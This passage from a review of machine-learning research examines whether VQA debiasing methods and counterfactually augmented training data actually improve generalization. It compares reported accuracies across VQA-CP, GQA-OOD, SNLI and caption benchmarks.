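If 80% of the training answers to a type of question are "yes" and 20% are "no", the program guesses "no" 80% of the time. It scored 83.3% on the test's yes/no questions, while the best published method in the comparison scored 72.8%. On yes/no questions held out from the training data, where the usual answers were the same as in training, the program scored 55.4% and an ordinary model scored 79.5%.

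The published methods were not this crude, but most relied in some way on knowing how the test differed from the training data. Nearly all the researchers also chose their models' settings using the test itself, because VQA-CP has no separate validation set. They checked performance on ordinary questions by retraining their models on VQA v2, which hid the damage because the answers there are more balanced and reversing the usual ones does less harm.

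A model could also score well on a contrast set made up only of altered yes/no questions by reversing its usual answers. Including the original questions prevents this, because the model would get those wrong, unless it can use a generation artifact to tell which questions were altered. Teney and colleagues recommend contrast-type examples for future tests, along with several different shifts between training and test data.

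Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, followed the recommendation about shifts. They built nine test sets from VQA v2. Each contains questions whose answers are rare for a particular cue, such as a question type, a keyword, an object in the image or a combination of these. They left the training data's natural tendencies in place and chose the models' settings using ordinary validation questions. The table compares a standard model, UpDn, with two versions meant to rely less on language priors.

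| | Ordinary test questions | VQA-CP v2 | Mean of the nine new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 65.2% | 41.6% | 46.8% |
| UpDn with LMH | 56.9% | 52.0% | 45.9% |
| UpDn with SSL | 64.8% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

LMH and SSL gained 10 and 16 points on VQA-CP, but both lost about a point on the new tests. LMH improved slightly on the new test based on question types, the cue it was designed to counter. The nine tests overlap, so their results are not independent.

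*Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern for models trained on altered examples. Its program masks the objects or words that matter most for an answer and assigns a new answer, such as "not green". The better of two versions raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 56.6%. Most of the gain came from yes/no and number questions, the kinds that Teney and colleagues had shown to be easy to game. On GQA-OOD, which compares common and rare answers within GQA, the same version raised accuracy only from 47.0% to 47.3%.

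The small gain on GQA-OOD does not prove that the method merely exploits VQA-CP. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) points out that GQA's training questions are already balanced, so there may be less bias to correct. But it reports that three methods designed around a specified bias did worse on GQA-OOD than plain UpDn. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should Vqa Expect Them To?* (2020), which introduced GQA-OOD, found no method that succeeded on every part of it.

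The problem also occurs in image classification. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) tests image classifiers on digits with seven spurious features, including the background colour and the shape of distracting objects. Standard training gave 42.0% accuracy when none of these features helped. When the researchers specified only the distractors' shape as the bias to remove, four of the five bias-mitigation methods scored lower, from 21.5% to 38.3%, and the fifth scored 44.1%.

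### Does training on contrast data carry over?

Researchers have studied training on contrast data most closely in language tasks, where they call such data "counterfactually augmented". People edit training examples so that the correct answer changes, and the model trains on both versions.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared two training sets of 8,300 sentence pairs, one made up of 1,700 original pairs and their edited versions, the other only of ordinary pairs. On a broader collection of texts, models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than those trained on the ordinary set. Small edits repeat most of the original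 wording, and the edited set had only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

When Huang and colleagues added the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which does not change the correct answer, models trained on the edited data did worse than those trained on the originals alone. They suspect that the edits had strengthened an existing link between negative words and contradiction. They still recommend edited data for testing.

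Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain with a simple linear model why this training can fail. Suppose two features, *r*₁ and *r*₂, are both sound evidence for the answer, while a third, *s*, is spurious:

1. In the original data, all three features predict the answer.
2. An annotator changes *r*₁ so that the opposite answer becomes correct, and leaves *r*₂ and *s* alone.
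3. The same values of *r*₂ and *s* now occur once with each answer, so neither predicts the answer any more.
4. A linear model trained on both versions relies only on *r*₁.

The edit removes the shortcut, but it also teaches the model to ignore *r*₂. If *r*₁ carries only a small part of the useful evidence, the model performs worse than one trained without edits.

Joshi and He found the same effect in a real language model, RoBERTa. In each run, they trained it on 1,400 sentence pairs, either ordinary examples or examples with one kind of edit, and tested it on several kinds of edit.

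| Training data | Tested on inserted words | Tested on replaced words | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on inserted words but lowered it on negation by 14 points. Some gains carried over to other kinds of edit. In a set of yes/no questions about short texts, training on replaced words raised accuracy on changed number words from 61.0% to 70.8%. Mixing more kinds of edit in a training set of the same size also improved accuracy on the broader collection of texts. The variety of edits therefore seems to matter, and a program with a few templates produces little variety.

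Hsieh and colleagues' results suggested that a vision-language model trained with false captions can do well just by recognising altered ones. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* by altering captions without changing their meaning. For "cutting board next to pan", the reworded caption is "cutting board near pan" and the false one is "cutting board far from pan". Both true captions should score higher than the false one.

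The table gives results for captions with replaced words. DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained on false captions and extra descriptions of each image. Kamath and colleagues trained the two models below it. The last two columns are calculated from their scores.

| Model | Original beats false caption | Both true captions beat it | Only the original does | Only the reworded caption does |
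|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 38.7% | 1.4% |
| CLIP trained on false captions | 73.9% | 55.7% | 18.2% | 2.8% |
| CLIP trained on false and reworded captions | 69.0% | 58.0% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 0% | 0% |

DAC-LLM scores 26 points higher than CLIP on the usual test, but only 2 points higher when the reworded caption must also beat the false one. The fall in DAC-LLM's score is weak evidence of a shortcut by itself, because even the score from random guessing falls by 16.7 points. The last two columns give stronger evidence. When only one true caption beat the false one, it was nearly always the original, as would happen if DAC-LLM had learned to give any altered caption a lower score. Adding reworded captions to the training data reduced this imbalance.

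Kamath and colleagues' scores suggest that some of the benefit of training on reworded captions carries over from one kind of edit to another, although they conclude that it does not. They measured how often both true captions outscored the false one on items with replaced words. After training on false and reworded captions that also had replaced words, this share was 12.2 points higher than CLIP's. After training on captions with swapped phrases instead, it was 4.8 points higher, though some of this smaller gain may come simply from additional training on COCO captions.

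Automating the edits adds another difficulty. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows mathematically that training on altered examples may not remove a model's dependence on spurious features if the program that alters them has to guess each example's most likely context. Image generators and language models often fill in missing context with what is typical.

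The choice of test can also hide a lack of transfer. *CF-VLM* (2025) adds one generated counterfactual example for each ordinary image-text pair and evaluates this method partly on ARO and VL-CheckList, where a model that scores only the text can often pick the right caption. Its tests of ordinary image classification and retrieval can show whether the training did harm, but they don't require a model to notice small changes. Bitton and colleagues' retraining on GQA has a related limit, because the same program generated the training and test questions.
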